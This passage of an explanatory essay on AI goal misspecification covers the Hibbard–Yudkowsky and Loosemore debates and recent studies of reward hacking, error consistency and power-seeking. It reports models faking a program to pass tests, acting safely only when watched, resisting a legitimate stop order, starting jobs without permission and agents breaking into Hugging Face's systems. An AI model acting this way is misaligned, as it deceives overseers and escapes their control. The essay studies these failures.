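Even a hedonist who does not object to the lack of consent has reason to want the procedure to be reversible, because it might not work as intended. Suppose a person is at 6 on the happiness scale. An operation has a 90% chance of raising them to 10 and a 10% chance of leaving them sounding contented but feeling nothing, which counts as 0. If the operation is permanent, its expected value is 0.9 × 10, or 9. If somebody can detect the failure at once and restore the person to 6, the expected value is 9.6.

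The hedonist should therefore prefer the reversible operation, but should still choose the permanent one over leaving the person at 6. On these figures, the hedonist would refuse the permanent operation only if its chance of failure were above 40%. Somebody who thinks hedonism may be mistaken has a further reason for caution, since a permanent change to everyone would leave nobody able to discover the mistake.

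Permanence can be a problem even when people consent. Mill thought society should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all later use of it. The same objection could apply to lifelong bliss if it takes away the ability to choose anything else. Nozick's 1974 experience machine avoids this problem, at least in theory, by letting people out every two years to decide about the next two.

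A similar exit would be of little use to Sledge, who no longer wants to leave. The operation would be reversible in practice only if someone the humanoids had not altered judged the result and had the power to reverse it.

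## Whether an advanced AI would take its goal literally

Some people doubt that a superintelligence would ever build the humanoids' world. They argue that a machine clever enough to take over the world would also realise that people who ask for happiness aren't asking for brain surgery. Researchers have debated this since at least 2003, and have returned to it because language models usually interpret requests as people intend them.

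### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on smiling faces

Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, distrusted Asimov's idea of governing robots by laws because laws are always ambiguous. He pictured a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he proposed giving machines emotions instead, above all an unconditional love for human beings. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this recogniser into far more intelligent machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative when they were not.

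Hibbard foresaw some of the dangers and warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because the machine might then learn behaviour that killed unhappy people. He wanted machines to value people as a mother values each of her children. He also suggested rewarding machines when people wanted their company, so that they would try to be good company without forcing themselves on anyone.

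On a mailing list in May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that a machine could satisfy such a recogniser with a euphoric drug, or with quintillions of tiny mannequins. The machine, he argued, would seem to work well until it was strong enough to replace people. Hibbard replied in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003; SIAI was an earlier name for MIRI) that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world and learns what happiness involves, including family life, freedom and meaningful work. He gave the example of babies, who start by valuing warmth and milk and grow up to love their mothers. He also wrote that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording".

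A good model of the world is compatible with either man's prediction. The machine could use it to predict that freedom makes people smile, and also that making mannequins smile takes fewer resources. Hibbard's prediction depends on the machine coming to value family and freedom themselves, as well as the recogniser's output. Something like this seems to happen in children, but Hibbard claimed that it would happen in every intelligent system and gave no proof.

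In a draft book chapter he circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with smiley faces. He asked whether an AI with a face-reading neural network as its objective would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused him of contradicting himself by describing an AI that was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but could not tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Hibbard said even simple networks could learn the difference. He also complained that Yudkowsky was attacking a proposal that Hibbard himself had since revised.

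Yudkowsky (2008) answered in *Magical Categories* that telling two images apart is trivial, since a computer only has to check whether any pixel differs, but that putting a new image in the category its trainers had in mind is hard. His counting argument is easier to follow with very small images. A black-and-white image of two pixels by two has 4 pixels, so there are 2⁴, or 16, possible images. A concept sorts each of these into "smile" or "not a smile", so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible concepts. If a trainer labels ten of the images, 64 concepts still agree with every label. For any unlabelled image, 32 of those concepts classify it as a smile and 32 do not.

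Yudkowsky gave the example of images measuring 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, far too many for any trainer to label. A learning system therefore needs a built-in preference among concepts, called its inductive bias, and the labels cannot guarantee that this preference matches the trainer's. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story whose source he could never trace. In the story, Army researchers trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it perfectly sorted the photographs they had not used in training. It did no better than chance on the Pentagon's photographs, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

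Yudkowsky then supposed that Hibbard had solved this problem and given the AI a perfect concept of a human smile. The AI would still best achieve its goal by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles and making copies of them. In Hibbard's revised proposal, people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky thought this would lead the AI to mass-produce things that resembled programmers agreeing.

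Hibbard's charge of contradiction does not hold for his own design, in which simple machines learn the recogniser and engineers install it in a cleverer one. The cleverer machine could know that a smiley face is not a person even though the recogniser gives smiley faces a high score. But Yudkowsky's counting argument shows only that a learner could draw the boundary in the wrong place. Whether it does so depends on its inductive bias and training.

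### Loosemore's nanny

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, turned Hibbard's complaint into an argument against all such scenarios. The title refers to a remark by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore's argument also covered MIRI's scenario of people in jars and Omohundro's resource-hungry machines. He wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed rewiring everybody's brain to make them happy in bottles. He found it odd to call a machine that made the same proposal superintelligent.

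Loosemore denied that he was holding machines to human standards and said he asked only that they be logically consistent. Suppose the programmers tell the nanny that its reasoning can go wrong, and that a plan so contrary to their intentions is a perfect example. The scenario makes sense only if the nanny replies that it doesn't care. This reply assumes that once the machine has reached a conclusion, it cannot consider that its reasoning may be wrong, whatever the evidence. Loosemore calls this assumption the "doctrine of logical infallibility".

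A superintelligence would know that its reasoning was fallible. Many of its abstract concepts would be imprecise, new information could overturn its beliefs, and its probabilities would contain errors. Updates to its reasoning software might have unexpected effects. It would also have to stop long searches early, and its answer might depend on where it stopped. Loosemore finds it unbelievable that a coherent system could know all this and still treat its conclusions as final.

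Loosemore traces the doctrine to a way of imagining AI that he calls Canonical Logical AI. Such a system stores knowledge as symbols with clear meanings and uses logic to combine them into statements. Its goals are also statements, and it chooses actions by their expected utility. He contrasts this with "swarm relaxation", in which the basic elements often have no clear meaning on their own and keep adjusting to one another to satisfy many weak constraints, none of them decisive. If the system's motives worked in the same way, a plan to drug everyone would have to fit with everything else it had learned about people. He counted about seven billion swarm systems with human-level general intelligence, all of them human beings, and no logical systems that came close.

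He ended by predicting that even a badly designed logical AI would notice the contradiction between what it knew and how it behaved. It would then redesign itself as a swarm system and so never become the nanny.

### Knowing what people meant

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI would reply that the nanny need not have made a reasoning error. It can believe its programmers when they say they never wanted a drip, and even agree that they designed the nanny badly. But its objective is still pleasure, and nobody has disputed that the drip produces the most pleasure.

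Suppose the drip yields 100 points of pleasure if it works and none if it fails, while better living conditions yield 70 for certain. A nanny that assigns the drip a 90% chance of working calculates an expected score of 90 and goes ahead. Doubts about its own reasoning could change this choice if they lowered that probability below 70%, but the programmers' protest is not evidence that the drip will fail. If the nanny instead scored 100 points for doing what the programmers meant and 0 otherwise, their protest would reduce the drip's expected score almost to nothing. A machine can therefore account for its own fallibility and still ignore a correction that has no bearing on its objective.

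*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes a comparison with humans from MIRI's 2017 technical agenda. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for reproduction do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent. They can understand the process that made them without wanting to serve its purposes.

In the essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care", Rob Bensinger of MIRI considered the obvious remedy of telling the machine to adopt its makers' real intentions as soon as it is clever enough to understand them. He answered that programmers would have to code this instruction at the start, when they did not fully understand human values themselves. If they made a mistake, the machine would eventually understand it but would still act on the mistaken goal. His argument depends on programmers having to set the goal before the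 machine can understand what they want.

*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* argues that people who could build human-level AI could give it an extremely broad range of goals. This narrower version of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis supports the possibility of such a machine, but neither version shows that one is likely.

The same reply weakens Loosemore's prediction that the machine would repair itself. A maximiser has good reason to correct faulty reasoning, since errors reduce the amount of pleasure or paperclips it produces. It has no similar reason to replace its goal, according to the argument that agents protect their goals. Loosemore's prediction depends on the machine treating its goal as one more conclusion that might be wrong, and he does not show that it would.

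Loosemore has a better answer about design, which is that programmers could add code that checks the machine's plans against what they say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of his paper, Loosemore asks why the machine would do this before checking whether the programmers minded. He thinks it would do so only if its designers had put efficiency above everything else, and that they could easily give efficiency a lower priority.

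Yudkowsky describes a machine that treats approval as a quantity to increase, while Loosemore describes one that must ask for approval before it acts. Asking first is safer, just as banning the machine from altering people who refuse was safer than penalizing it for doing so. But asking has the same weakness if the machine can influence the answer before it asks.

A check that relies on people to object is weaker. In Yudkowsky's story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a device makes chosen outcomes more likely. It has a regret button and treats any future in which the user presses the button as extremely bad. When something goes wrong and the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on him before he can press it.

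### An underspecified goal

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts the assumption in most of this debate that the machine has a definite goal to take literally, even when that goal is to make paperclips. He asks whether staples count as paperclips, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they snap when used. He also asks whether clips count if nobody has any paper left to clip. Designers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal was.

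Petersen describes an apparent logical obstacle to a machine learning a better goal, which he calls Hume's dilemma. The machine needs some standard for judging the new goal better, and that standard would then seem to have been its real goal all along. Petersen replies that people routinely learn new goals. Someone who wants to be happy still has to work out what happiness consists of, and does so by looking for an answer that fits their other aims and beliefs. He argues that this kind of coherence is substantial enough to guide the search, but too formal to be a goal itself.

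Petersen then argues from coherence to ethics. He starts with Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street pointed out that this man would book a painful operation for a Tuesday, knowing that on the day he would be horrified and cancel it, so he might have to hire thugs to drag himself there. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. But for software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a separate successor with the same purpose.

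Petersen also sees no sharp line between the machine and its designers. The machine is their successor, so their purposes are relevant when it fills in the details of its own. It can guess why people want paperclips, and will aim to make useful ones. If its designer were a mad scientist taking revenge on her first boss at an office supply store, it would also consider the purposes of the people who had shaped hers, and eventually everybody's. Petersen says that making all these aims cohere plausibly is ethical reasoning, and that a superintelligence would be exceptionally good at it.

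The most doubtful step in Petersen's argument is the one back to the designers. A machine could use their purposes as evidence of what "paperclip" means without adopting those purposes, much as people can learn what natural selection favored without making it their own goal. Coherence also doesn't determine which goal the machine has, since it could coherently count only clips that somebody might use, or every piece of wire bent into the right shape. Petersen himself mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible.

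Petersen also allows that if designers could specify a clip exactly, down to the alloy and the tolerances, the machine might have nothing left to learn, and "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be highly ethical at about 30%, because his argument depends on six claims all being true, five taken from Bostrom and one of his own. If the six were independent and each had a probability of 82%, the chance that all were true would be about 30%.

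### What language models change

The programmers in Bensinger's argument have to fix a goal before the machine can understand it. A language model, by contrast, first gains a good grasp of what people usually mean by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then train it further to respond as people want, without writing down a formula for happiness or anything else.

This gives some support to both Hibbard and Loosemore. A language model would be unlikely to mistake a galaxy of molecular smiley faces for human happiness, so a machine can evidently learn to draw some boundaries roughly where people do. Language models are also neural networks, which have more in common with Loosemore's swarm than with his logical machine. But Loosemore also counts human beings as swarm systems, and some of them have forced their ideas of a good life on millions of others, so sensitivity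 to context does not guarantee that a system will be kind.

In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, should lead MIRI's researchers to conclude that alignment was easier than they had thought. He distinguished three things that people often confuse.

| | What it requires | Barnett's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding human values | The system has the knowledge somewhere inside it | MIRI never doubted that an advanced AI could do this |
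| Specifying human values | People have a usable function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would | GPT-4 is probably on the way to providing one |
| Caring about human values | The system is motivated to promote them | He does not claim this for GPT-4 |

The argument was mainly about the middle row. People could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good, and usually get a reasonable answer. Barnett thought MIRI had expected this to be hard. He cited a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse has a broom fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task.

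Soares instead remembered people saying that an AI could of course read Wikipedia, observe some human beings and work out what they valued, but that making it care would be hard. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general. Barnett suspects this explains some of their pessimism. In 2010, Yudkowsky applauded a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that were true, language understanding would have come too late to help with alignment.

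Much of the exchange was about who had said what, and one later reviewer judged that it had made essentially no progress. Another thought that opinion had shifted, because people in 2007 believed that only a superintelligence could extract human values in a convenient form, and that it would kill everyone, but by 2023 they knew that a language model could approximately do this without killing anyone. A year after the post, Barnett admitted that he had worded it carelessly and restated his main point. He said that around 2015 many people had expected a general AI to follow a stated goal rigidly to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them.

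Goodhart's law still applies to even a very good specification if a maximiser uses it as its objective. If the specification wrongly approves one plan in a million, a machine that searches a billion plans would find about a thousand such mistakes. Many could involve technology that nobody has had to judge. Yudkowsky similarly noted in "Magical Categories" that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not teach an AI what to do about a patient on life support. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and says MIRI's earlier essays did not demand it. He may be right about the essays, but the mistakes would be just as dangerous.

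Barnett's restated point also bears on whether a model cares about what people want. If a model reliably does what people mean, training has given it something that works like caring, at least in the situations it has met. Concluding that the model is safe requires assuming that this behaviour will continue when it is much more powerful, while those who expect disaster have to assume that the behaviour will break down. GPT-4's behaviour does not establish either assumption. A model that cared about Mickey's wishes would fill the cauldron and stop, but so would one that was only cooperating until it was stronger. The word "usually" in Barnett's claim also matters, because current models at times exploit the letter of their tests, which researchers call reward hacking.

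A language model's goals, if it has any, come from its training rather than from the instructions it reads. It could interpret every request correctly and still have picked up a goal that nobody stated, as in Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story.

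## How ordinary misalignment differs, and what tests of single-goal behaviour show

Researchers can observe, repeat and count the failures of current AI systems, unlike those of the paperclip machine or the humanoids. Current systems exploit the tests that measure their work, learn rules that suit their training but not later situations, and give answers that vary between attempts. They also flatter people, which is closely connected with training on human approval. Some of these failures resemble the pursuit of a single goal more than others do, and several recent studies have looked for that resemblance directly.

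### Ordinary failures

Reward hacking means scoring well on a training or test measure without doing the intended task. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven language models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them maintenance jobs. Each job came with automatic tests, and the models saw the results as they worked. One job was to compile SQLite, a widely used database program, with a tool that records which parts of the code have run. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, couldn't do it. It read the test file, wrote a fake program that gave the answers the tests expected, and made dummy files to satisfy the remaining checks. It described this plan in its working notes.

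GPT-5 mini passed the tests with a fake program instead of the compiled copy of SQLite it was asked for. This differs from the stories about genies and smiling faces, where instructions are taken too literally, because a fake program doesn't satisfy even a very literal reading of the request.

Grok 4 Fast, a model from xAI, rarely gamed the tests, but it also gave up on difficult jobs after four or five turns and never opened the folder that contained the tests. It completed at most 43% of its jobs, while GPT-5.2 completed up to 75%. Azarm and colleagues conclude that a model games tests when it understands how they work, is under pressure to succeed and keeps trying when it fails. A model may therefore look honest because it gives up early, and a more capable successor may game the tests.

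Training can teach such habits. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes language models trained by reinforcement learning in four games, each with a loophole the models weren't told about but often found. Some learned to behave safely only when a situation looked like a test. Others learned to overstate their confidence in their answers or to alter a score that the game had left exposed. Their performance on the real task sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer who checked only task performance would have missed the problem. The tricks carried over to other games to a limited extent.

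Even with accurate rewards, a system can learn the wrong goal if two goals lead to the same behaviour during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The usual example is an agent trained on a platform game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it.

SysAdmin may contain a more recent case. The instructions at the start of each run mentioned a security code, ALPHA-7. Partway through, the researchers sent an alert that contained the code and told the model to abandon its task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts. It argued that a real alert would arrive as a system message, the channel operators use, and that someone must have stolen the code to impersonate an operator. But the researchers had no way to send Claude a system message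 in the middle of a conversation.

Distrusting strangers who claim authority is sensible for a model that talks to the public, but here it led the model to resist a legitimate order to stop. The behaviour looks like the resistance to shutdown that Omohundro predicted, but the model's stated reason was doubt about who had sent the message, rather than a wish to finish the job. Azarm and colleagues do not call it goal misgeneralisation, and the same behaviour could come from poor judgement about evidence.

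Other failures have no consistent direction. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, and its answer differed in nearly every sample. A single alarming answer could therefore mislead someone into concluding that the model wanted to survive.

### How they compare with the two scenarios

| Failure | Where the error enters | One stable aim? | Power needed | Does harm show early? | Can people correct it? |
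|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip machine | In the goal that designers write, or in the goal that training produces | Yes | Enough to defeat all opposition | Perhaps not, since it may cooperate while it is weak | Not once it can resist |
| Humanoids | In a goal that leaves out consent | Yes | Enough to override everyone's refusal | Yes, but the people who notice soon lose the wish to object | Not unless unaltered people keep control |
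| Reward hacking | In a measure that accepts more than the intended task | Often only until the test ends | Little, though harm grows with power | Yes, if somebody checks the work as well as the score | Usually, though other loopholes may remain |
| Goal misgeneralisation | In training that fits more than one goal | Possibly, and it may be the wrong one | Little, though harm grows with power | Only in situations that differ from training | Usually, with more varied training |
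| Inconsistent error | In the individual attempt | No | Little, if one bad action is enough | Usually, if somebody repeats the test | Partly, by combining several attempts |

Goal misgeneralisation is the closest of these ordinary failures to Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story, in which the machine ends up with a goal that nobody wrote. The LessWrong entry now calls that machine a "squiggle maximizer". In the coin game, the agent learned to run to the right, which was closely related to what its trainers wanted and had earned it rewards. A goal of making molecular squiggles would be unrelated to anything the trainers had in mind. The coin game shows that a system can learn an unintended goal and pursue it competently, but it gives no reason to expect a goal as strange as making squiggles.

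Reward hacking could also lead to disaster without any one machine taking over. In the first part of *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning will make people much better at reaching goals they can easily measure than goals they can't. A government might reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and a company might raise its customers' reported satisfaction without improving their lives. Each step would look like progress, but people would gradually lose their influence over the direction of society, because systems pursuing measurable goals would outcompete human judgement about goals that are hard to measure.

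The failure Christiano describes resembles that of the recommender in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, whose revenue kept rising after people's utility had begun to fall. As in the humanoids' world, a satisfaction survey would give good results. But Christiano's account does not require any system to seek power or keep the same aim for long. People could in principle correct each measure as it failed, if they noticed in time and still had enough influence to change it.

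### Whether errors are systematic or random

A maximiser with the wrong goal should fail in the same direction every time. Hägele and colleagues tried to measure how far the errors of current models fit that description. They used a standard division of error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. The researchers then calculated what they call "error-incoherence", the share of the error that came from variance. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

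Suppose a factory needs 100 parts, and its manager asks a model many times how many to order.

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 105 or 115, equally often | 100 | 25 | 125 | 0.2 |
| 98 or 104, equally often | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.9 |

The study used versions of this formula suited to multiple-choice questions and software tests. In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, real software bugs, and questions about risky attitudes such as a wish to survive. For most tasks, the researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards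 the lowest point of a mathematical function.

The "Hot Mess" paper's firmest finding is that, on every task and for every frontier model, the share of error from variance rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post on LessWrong, accepts that the paper could have reported this result honestly. But a commenter under the post considers the result trivial, arguing that models both reason for longer and make more mistakes on harder questions. Harder questions shouldn't make a model's goals worse, so on this argument the share of error from variance would rise anyway.

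Hägele and colleagues had partly dealt with this objection by comparing long and short answers to the same question. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the errors in the longer answers were much less consistent, so the difficulty of the question cannot fully explain the inconsistency. The comparison does not show that long reasoning is the cause, because a model that is already prone to inconsistent errors may take longer to reach an answer.

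A larger reasoning budget made most models' errors slightly more consistent, perhaps because it gave them more chance to correct themselves. Averaging several answers worked better. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, so averaging 32 answers left about one thirty-second of it, while bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world usually can't use this method, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

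Results on model size were mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were slightly less consistent, but the researchers describe that trend as noisy. In the imitation experiment, bias fell faster than variance as models got larger, which the researchers interpret as learning the right target sooner than learning to reach it reliably.

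The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. For example, an AI that should be running a nuclear power plant might get distracted by French poetry. They think this makes research on reward hacking relatively more important, because a badly chosen training objective would produce bias that does not disappear as models improve. Their tasks had clear right answers and, in their view, almost no error from badly chosen objectives. The study therefore cannot estimate how often a flawed objective would lead a capable system astray, which is the danger in Bostrom's original story.

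The LessWrong critique's main objection is to the word "incoherence". In everyday use it suggests a muddled agent that could not carry out a plan, but the measure is only a proportion. The last model in the table above is better than the first in every practical way, yet its incoherence score is 0.9 instead of 0. A superintelligence with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would also count as highly incoherent. Another commenter adds that the best strategy in some games, such as rock, paper, scissors, is to choose moves at random, so the measure could count excellent play as noise.

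The critique also argues that the evidence on model size tends to count against the paper's emphasis. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on four of five groups of questions, and slightly less consistent errors only on the hardest group. In the imitation experiment, the small models failed because they lacked ability, so their bias reveals little about what a capable system would aim for. A system only pretending to share people's goals would also behave well throughout such tests, like the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

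In reply, one of the paper's authors agreed with some of these points and suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, since the study had not measured how many errors a model makes or whether its errors within a single attempt are related. The author also accepted that some of the writing, especially in the accompanying blog post, overstated what the results imply about superintelligence.

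The finding does not rule out a dangerous agent whose goal changes between runs. Suppose an agent settled on making paperclips in one run and staples in the next, and pursued either with great skill. Most of its error would count as variance, because its results would differ so much between runs, but each run could be a catastrophe. A commenter who defends the paper thinks such an agent is unlikely, because anything that lost track of its goal so easily would also lose track of it during a run. That may be true, but the study did not test it. The finding about length does count against the simpler fear that the longer current models work on a problem, the more their mistakes will serve one hidden goal.

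### Runaway behaviour in simple simulations

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026), in *BioBlue*, tracked models' behaviour within single long runs, where the pursuit of one goal should appear. They gave each of two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten runs of 100 steps. At each step, the model read a description of the situation and the full record of its earlier choices and their scores, then replied with one or two numbers.

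| Task | What the model had to do | What usually went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable resource | Harvest steadily without using up the stock | Haiku took too much, while GPT-4o mini took too little and fell into repeating cycles |
| One bounded quantity | Keep it near a target | Very little |
| Two bounded quantities | Keep both near their targets | One rose far above its target, or the model neglected one |
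| Two unlimited goals | Divide up to 10 units a step evenly between them | One goal received everything |

The most extreme run was one of GPT-4o mini's attempts to manage two bounded quantities, each with a target of 100. Starting at step 31, it added 15 units to the second quantity, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount in this way with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was adding 325, and it finished 10,978 above the target. In all the steps the paper prints, it kept the first quantity within 10 of its target.

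In a run with two unlimited goals, Haiku initially divided its units fairly evenly, but from step 11 it gave all ten to the first goal at every step shown. The first total ended at 1,076 and the second at 154. Both goals had diminishing returns, so under the scoring formula the last ten units earned slightly less than one point, but would have earned about six if Haiku had given them to the second goal. The imbalance also reduced the score by 460 points at that step.

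Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that these failures are too orderly to be confusion and that they systematically resemble a runaway optimiser. They do resemble one in that a number rises without limit while the model ignores a warning repeated at every step. But the model was not maximising its score. At step 99 of the extreme run, GPT-4o mini earned 325 points for the units it added and lost about 110,000 for exceeding the target. It would have scored far higher by adding nothing. If it had been maximising only the points for adding units, it would presumably have chosen an enormous number at once instead of raising the number by five at a time.

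A steady increase of five looks more like the continuation of a sequence. Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose this as one explanation and call it self-imitation. Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and the prompt in these runs contains a growing list of the model's own choices. After enough entries, the most likely continuation may be another of the same kind. The researchers also suggest that models default to maximising when they are unsure, that their training adds up different scores in a way that favours extremes, or that their internal state drifts during long repetitive tasks.

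The researchers do not claim to know which explanation is right. A useful experiment would remove the model's earlier choices from the prompt and show only the present situation, which they say would normally be enough to do the task well. If the runaway behaviour disappeared, self-imitation would be the likely cause. If it continued, the case for a tendency to maximise would be stronger.

The paper gives no failure rates. It relies on a manual reading of the logs, prints extracts chosen to illustrate each kind of failure, and reports that some runs went well throughout. Telling the models to balance the two unlimited goals improved the results but did not remove the problem. The experiments therefore show that models can slide into something that looks like single-minded pursuit even when the instructions and scores discourage it. They do not show how common this is, or whether it happens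 in the much more capable models of 2026. The success with one bounded quantity also suggests that the models understood the idea of having enough but had difficulty applying it to two quantities at once.

### Tests for power-seeking

If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, a machine with one open-ended goal should also try to gain resources and avoid being switched off. InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark, checks models' written responses for signs of this. Its 76 tasks give a model chances to evade shutdown, hack computers, copy itself, hide unwanted behaviour, pretend to be aligned or deceive people. A second model judges whether each response shows such reasoning.

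*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to follow one model through its training. The model was OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers released copies saved at many stages. It learned first from example answers, then from preferences between answers, and finally through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. This last stage directly rewards success at an objective, so if the power-seeking argument that Amodei criticised is right, power-seeking should increase during this stage.

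| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After learning from preferences | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The rate rose at first and then fell to less than half its starting level. Between the first row and the last, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental reasoning and 3 began to. If training had made no difference, a split that uneven would occur only about one time in fifty. Alparslan and colleagues also found that the wording of the prompts, some of which openly invite harm, could not explain the pattern. In a preliminary test of a larger model in the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

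The early peak is less certain than the final fall. When a different model judged the same responses, it agreed with the first judge on 88% of them for the final model but only 55% at step 200, which is little better than chance. The researchers also cut every response off at 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words. If the model learned to reason at greater length before answering, the judge may have seen less of its answer at later stages, which could explain part of the fall.

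What a model writes can also differ from what it would do. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), which uses similar prompts, counts a response as convergent if it proposes or endorses a strategy such as evading monitoring. A model could write such a response because it is completing the story in the prompt, and it could also leave out a plan that it would carry out given the chance.

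SysAdmin tested the actions of seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, as they worked through 2,800 jobs on a computer they could explore freely. Azarm and colleagues looked for actions that gained access, resources or permanence beyond what the job required, such as a model adding its own key while setting up a secure login for other people. An AI judge flagged 51 jobs, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no other model exceeded about 1.5%.

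Even the highest figure probably overstates the tendency. Gemini could see a list of upcoming jobs, and after finishing one it often started the next without permission, sometimes inventing instructions from the job's title. The researchers think much of this was hallucination. Their judge could detect real privilege-seeking, since it flagged every run in which they had explicitly told a model to seek more privileges. But the reviewers examined only a sample of the jobs the judge had not flagged, and the judge was told to ignore some unnecessary uses of administrator rights when they were standard practice.

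In some runs, the researchers warned the models that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of the tests. The average rate of flagged behaviour was 1% with this threat alone and 2% without any added pressure, so there is no sign that the threat made models seek power. It did lead Opus 4.6 to keep checking its pass rate and to go back and repair earlier failures when the rate was below 70%, explaining that it wanted to avoid termination. This is close to the reasoning of Omohundro's chess robot, but Opus always finished its assigned job first, never hid what it was doing and protected itself only by doing more of the work.

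These low rates are good news about current models in ordinary jobs, but they are weak evidence against the argument for resource capture, because each job lasted at most 25 turns. As in Gallow's example of the AI sent out for milk, a system with a short errand would waste time by gathering power first. The flagged behaviour appeared in 8.7% of jobs that took 16 to 20 turns but only 1% of those that took five or fewer, although Gemini's hallucinations may explain some of the difference. Azarm and colleagues suggest testing models over days or weeks, when extra control would have time to become useful.

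An incident in July 2026 involved far more agents, working for longer. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, the agents seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

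The incident resembles the thought experiments in that the agents sought access to somebody else's computers as a means to another end, as we would expect from the argument about instrumental goals. But a passing score on a test is a limited aim, and nothing in METR's finding suggests that the agents shared a lasting goal that would have given them a use for Hugging Face afterwards. Reward hacking describes the incident better than single-goal pursuit does. The incident also shows that sufficiently capable agents can seriously harm outsiders while pursuing a limited aim, much as Bostrom's machine with a target of 32 paperclips could still find reasons to acquire more resources.

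## What happens when AI is trained to please its users

Flattery is the failure of current AI systems that most resembles the humanoids' service, because people often enjoy it. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with people, praises them or reassures them more than it should. Developers don't intend this, but they train models partly on whether people like the answers, which is only a proxy for whether the answers leave them better off.

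### How ratings become a reward

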